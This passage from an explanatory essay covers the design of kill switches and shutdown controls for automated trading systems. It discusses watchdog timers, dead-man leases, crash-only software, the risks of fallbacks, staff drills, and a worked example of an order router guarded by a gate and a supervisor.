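0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0109 a year, or about once in 92 years

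The combined failure is now almost 11 times as likely. Making the shutdown system ten times as reliable would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared sensor.

Two programs on different machines may share a login service, network, data feed or code library, as well as a sensor. In the Amazon outage of October 2025, many of the repair tools depended on the program that had failed. Separate equipment costs money and needs maintenance. It also causes more false alarms, because two sensors sometimes disagree even when both are within their normal error.

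### Watchdogs and dead-man controls

A watchdog timer stops or restarts a program that has frozen. For example, a circuit counts down from half a second, and the program resets the count every tenth of a second. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer or switches off its output.

A simple watchdog timer does not detect a program that is running but doing the wrong thing. Knight's router could have reset such a timer on every pass through its endless loop. A better design resets the timer only after a separate check passes, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. The check has to be quick, or the watchdog will stop healthy programs on busy days.

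A dead-man control needs continual action from a person to keep a machine running. A train driver holds down a pedal, and the brakes come on if he collapses and releases it. Computers can do the same with a lease, a permission that expires unless another system renews it. If a router's lease lasts two seconds, the router stops soon after its supervisor fails, even if no stop command can reach it.

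If a system stops whenever it loses contact with its supervisor, any fault in the supervisor or the network between them can cause a false stop, as when healthy servers at Amazon lost their leases in October 2025. Designers can require several signs of trouble before the shutdown control acts, as on Deepwater Horizon, but the control may then fail to act if one sign is missing.

### Programs that only crash

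Most programs can either shut down in an orderly way, saving their data, or crash. Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed removing the orderly shutdown. They reasoned that every program will crash at some point and must be able to recover, so a second way to stop only adds code and opportunities for bugs.

In a crash-only system, the off switch is outside the program and uses none of its code. On a Unix computer, for example, the operating system can end a program without giving it a chance to respond. When the program restarts, it always runs its recovery routine, which reads the last saved state and continues from there. Recovery code is normally dormant, but here it runs at every start, so its faults are more likely to show up in ordinary use.

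Candea and Fox found that crashing a computer and letting it recover could be faster than a clean reboot. A Linux computer took 104 seconds to shut down properly and restart, but 75 seconds to recover from a crash. For Windows XP the times were 61 and 48 seconds. They called this a casual comparison, and they lost no important data in either case. Their early prototype, which restarted individual components, completed 78% more requests while faults were occurring than a version without such restarts.

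When restarts cause little disruption, a recovery program can also restart a component that merely looks faulty, because leaving a faulty component running may do much more harm than restarting a healthy one.

The method requires programs to keep anything important in separate storage that survives crashes, which slows them down. Most requests must also be safe to repeat. Setting a price to $20 is safe, but an order to buy 100 shares is not, because sending it twice buys 200. Giving each order a unique number solves this if the receiver ignores repeated numbers. Candea and Fox designed the method for internet services that handle many short tasks, and expected it to be impractical for some other software. It would not have suited Ariane 5's navigation units, which could not restart in flight.

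### The case against rarely used alternatives

A fallback is a different way of getting the same result when the normal way fails. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, a 2019 Amazon blog post by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, argues that large computer services should almost never have one. Gabrielson says he based it on a 2006 internal document called *Modes Considered Harmful*.

His main example is an outage in about 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for its products, which it looked up in a supply-chain database. The database could not handle that many requests, so Amazon gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the web server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database, and it locked up.

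Suppose 1,000 web servers each made 100 lookups a second and the caches answered 99% of them. The database would receive 1,000 requests a second in normal use and 100,000 if all the caches failed. The fallback to the database could handle the failure of one cache but not of all of them. It brought down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

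Gabrielson objected that engineers cannot easily test a fallback under the conditions in which it will run, so its bugs may stay hidden for years. He also asked why a firm would not use the fallback all the time if it were good enough to rely on. He preferred to make the normal path more reliable, or to have several copies share the work continuously. If a fallback is essential, Amazon tries to run it in live use as often as possible.

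The argument is persuasive for shipping speeds, which a page can omit, but a firm cannot omit its kill switch or run it continuously. It can, however, use the switch every day. If a broker ends each trading day by using the kill function, staff will know within a day if it has stopped working. By the formula for idle safety devices, a switch that develops a hidden fault every five years would be broken about 1 time in 10 with yearly tests, but about 1 time in 2,500 with a test on each of the year's 250 trading days.

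Routine use of the shutdown mechanism after the close tests it only in a quiet market and on the same easy case every day, so a firm still needs tests with heavy traffic and unusual cases.

### Drills and permission to stop

A drill shows how long people take to shut a system down, which an equipment test cannot. Staff have to notice the alarm, find the right procedure, work out who is in charge and use a login that may have expired. A drill is most useful when it comes without warning and the usual expert is away. But drills take people from their work, and a drill on a live system can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Firms can avoid that risk by practising decisions on a copy of the system and testing the real switch when the market is closed.

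The person on duty also needs advance permission to stop the system. A written rule might be: "If a router is sending orders that nobody can explain within 30 seconds, stop it. You do not need approval." European trading rules require a policy on using the kill function, but if staff must first find a manager, the shutdown would still be slow.

The stakes usually favour stopping. Suppose a needless stop costs $10,000 and each minute of a real fault costs $10 million, roughly the average at Knight. If stopping at once saves one minute, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above:

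$10,000 ÷ $10 million = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

An employee who expects blame for a false alarm will wait until they are much more certain of a fault before stopping the system. The firm therefore has to promise not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and to keep that promise even when the stop was expensive. Because this could encourage careless stops, the firm should review each false alarm to find out what made a healthy system look faulty, then improve the display or the alarm. If a firm never has a false alarm, its staff may be waiting too long to stop the system.

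### A worked example: an order router

A hypothetical broker's router normally sends 100 child orders a second, averaging $6,000 each. Two other machines, which share no code with the router, can stop it.

The first is a gate that holds the only connections to the exchanges, so every order must pass through it. It receives each customer's parent order directly from the order-entry system, because a faulty router could supply the wrong number of shares. For each parent order, the gate adds the shares already traded to those still on order, and rejects any child order that would take the total above the number the customer ordered. It also rejects any single order above $100,000 and any flow above 1,000 orders a second.

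The second is a supervisor, which receives its own copy of the exchanges' trade reports. It adds up all trades that match no customer's order and signals the gate to stop the router if the total exceeds $10 million. Purchases and sales must both count towards this total. Knight's purchases and sales almost cancelled out, so a limit on the difference between them would have counted only about $350 million of its $6.65 billion.

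The gate needs a new permission from the supervisor every second and stops the router if it receives none for three seconds. If the gate does not respond to a stop command, the supervisor can cut its connections at the network switch. The exchanges then cancel any resting orders under cancel-on-disconnect. The person on duty has a button that sends the same commands.

A stop then follows four steps:

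1. **Refuse.** The gate blocks new orders but lets cancellations through, and does not count them towards the message limit.
2. **Cancel.** The gate asks each exchange to cancel all the router's resting orders. If an exchange does not confirm within two seconds, the supervisor cuts that connection.
3. **Hold.** Staff work out what the firm owns from the exchanges' reports, without using the router's own records. Nobody trades on the firm's behalf in the affected shares until this is done, but the hold has a time limit of 15 minutes because prices keep moving.
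4. **Unwind.** A separate desk, using a different system, sells the unwanted shares in small amounts. Compliance staff first decide whether the firm must announce the error, which Everbright did too late.

If the router develops Knight's fault and sends 400 unwanted orders a second, worth $2.4 million, the gate blocks the first excess order on each parent, so no harm reaches the market. The other columns below show what happens if someone has accidentally disabled that check, as Citigroup's technicians did with their check for duplicate orders. In the last column, the supervisor also fails to act.

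| | Gate | Supervisor | Person with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Before the order leaves | 4.7 s | 60 s |
| Deciding | none | none | 30 s |
| Acting | none | 0.1 s | 5 s |
| Taking effect | none | 1 s | 2 s |
| Time to stop | 0 s | 5.8 s | 97 s |
| Unwanted shares | none | $11.5 million | $228 million |
| Loss at 7% | none | $0.8 million | $16 million |

The supervisor takes 4.7 seconds because the trades take 4.2 seconds to reach $10 million and the reports take another half second to arrive. The position stops growing once the gate refuses new orders, so the last second or two adds little. The 7% is Knight's approximate rate of loss, which is probably too high for smaller positions. The human times are guesses that drills would have to confirm, and they assume that staff already have permission to stop trading. Looking for the cause first, as Knight's staff did, could add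 many minutes.

After the gate is reset, the router stays off until both an engineer who can state what went wrong and a risk manager who does not work for the trading desk approve a restart. Goldman's staff lifted blocks without knowing what had caused them, and this rule would at least have required an explanation. Once the restart is approved, the router starts on one server with a $1 million limit, and the other servers follow if it works normally.

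The broker could test the design on this schedule:

| Test | When | Faults it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Send an excessive order in a test share | Every morning | Disabled checks and wrong limits |
| End the day with the kill function | Every evening | Broken button, expired logins |
| Cut one exchange's connection after hours | Every month | Wrong cancel-on-disconnect settings |
| Freeze the gate and let the supervisor act | Every quarter | Hidden dependence on the gate |
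| Hold a surprise drill on a copy at twice the normal traffic | Twice a year | Slow decisions, delayed commands |
| Repeat all the tests that apply | After any change | Faults the change introduced |

The design would not stop every error. If a customer or trader enters the wrong parent order, as happened at Citigroup, every child order will match it and both machines will accept the trades. Limits on parent orders have to catch that kind of mistake before the order reaches the router.

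### Where the principles conflict

Staged changes are safer than instant ones, but a stop is most useful when it is instant. The broker can have both if the fast route is built to carry only stop commands. New limits, new settings and restart commands can go out one server at a time. Even a stop command can be faulty, but using the kill function daily reduces that risk. Daily use also answers the concern at Amazon that an urgent route might fail if nobody used it every day.

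Automatic stops work best where the limit is clear and a false alarm does little harm, as with a single router. A person should decide whether to stop the whole firm, because doing so can leave many hedges unfinished. A person should also decide when to restart. An automatic restart after a fixed delay would suit a brief network fault but would also restart a router that was still faulty.

Whether a control should fail open or closed depends on which action is harmless. If the gate has an internal error, it should refuse new orders and still pass cancellations, failing closed for orders and open for cancellations. Requiring the supervisor's permission to trade also fails closed, so trading stops whenever the supervisor is down. A supervisor that works 99.9% of the time would halt trading for about 1.6 hours in a year of 250 trading days of six and a half hours. A second supervisor that could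 give permission when the first is down would cut this to about six seconds if the two failed independently. Each supervisor would also need to be able to order a stop by itself, so that a faulty one could not keep a runaway router going.

An emergency stop has to be easy to use, which also makes it easy to use by accident or out of malice. Machine builders shroud the button to prevent accidental presses, and a broker can keep its button in a room that only trading and risk staff can enter. Requiring a second person to approve each stop would protect better against a disgruntled employee, but at the example's rate, a 30-second wait would add $72 million of unwanted shares and about $5 million of losses. A malicious stop of one router would cost far less, since the broker could send its orders through another system while it investigated. It therefore makes sense to let one person stop a router,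 require two to restart it, and record every use of the button. Disconnecting the whole firm does more damage, so some firms may reasonably require two people to approve it, provided both are always on duty.
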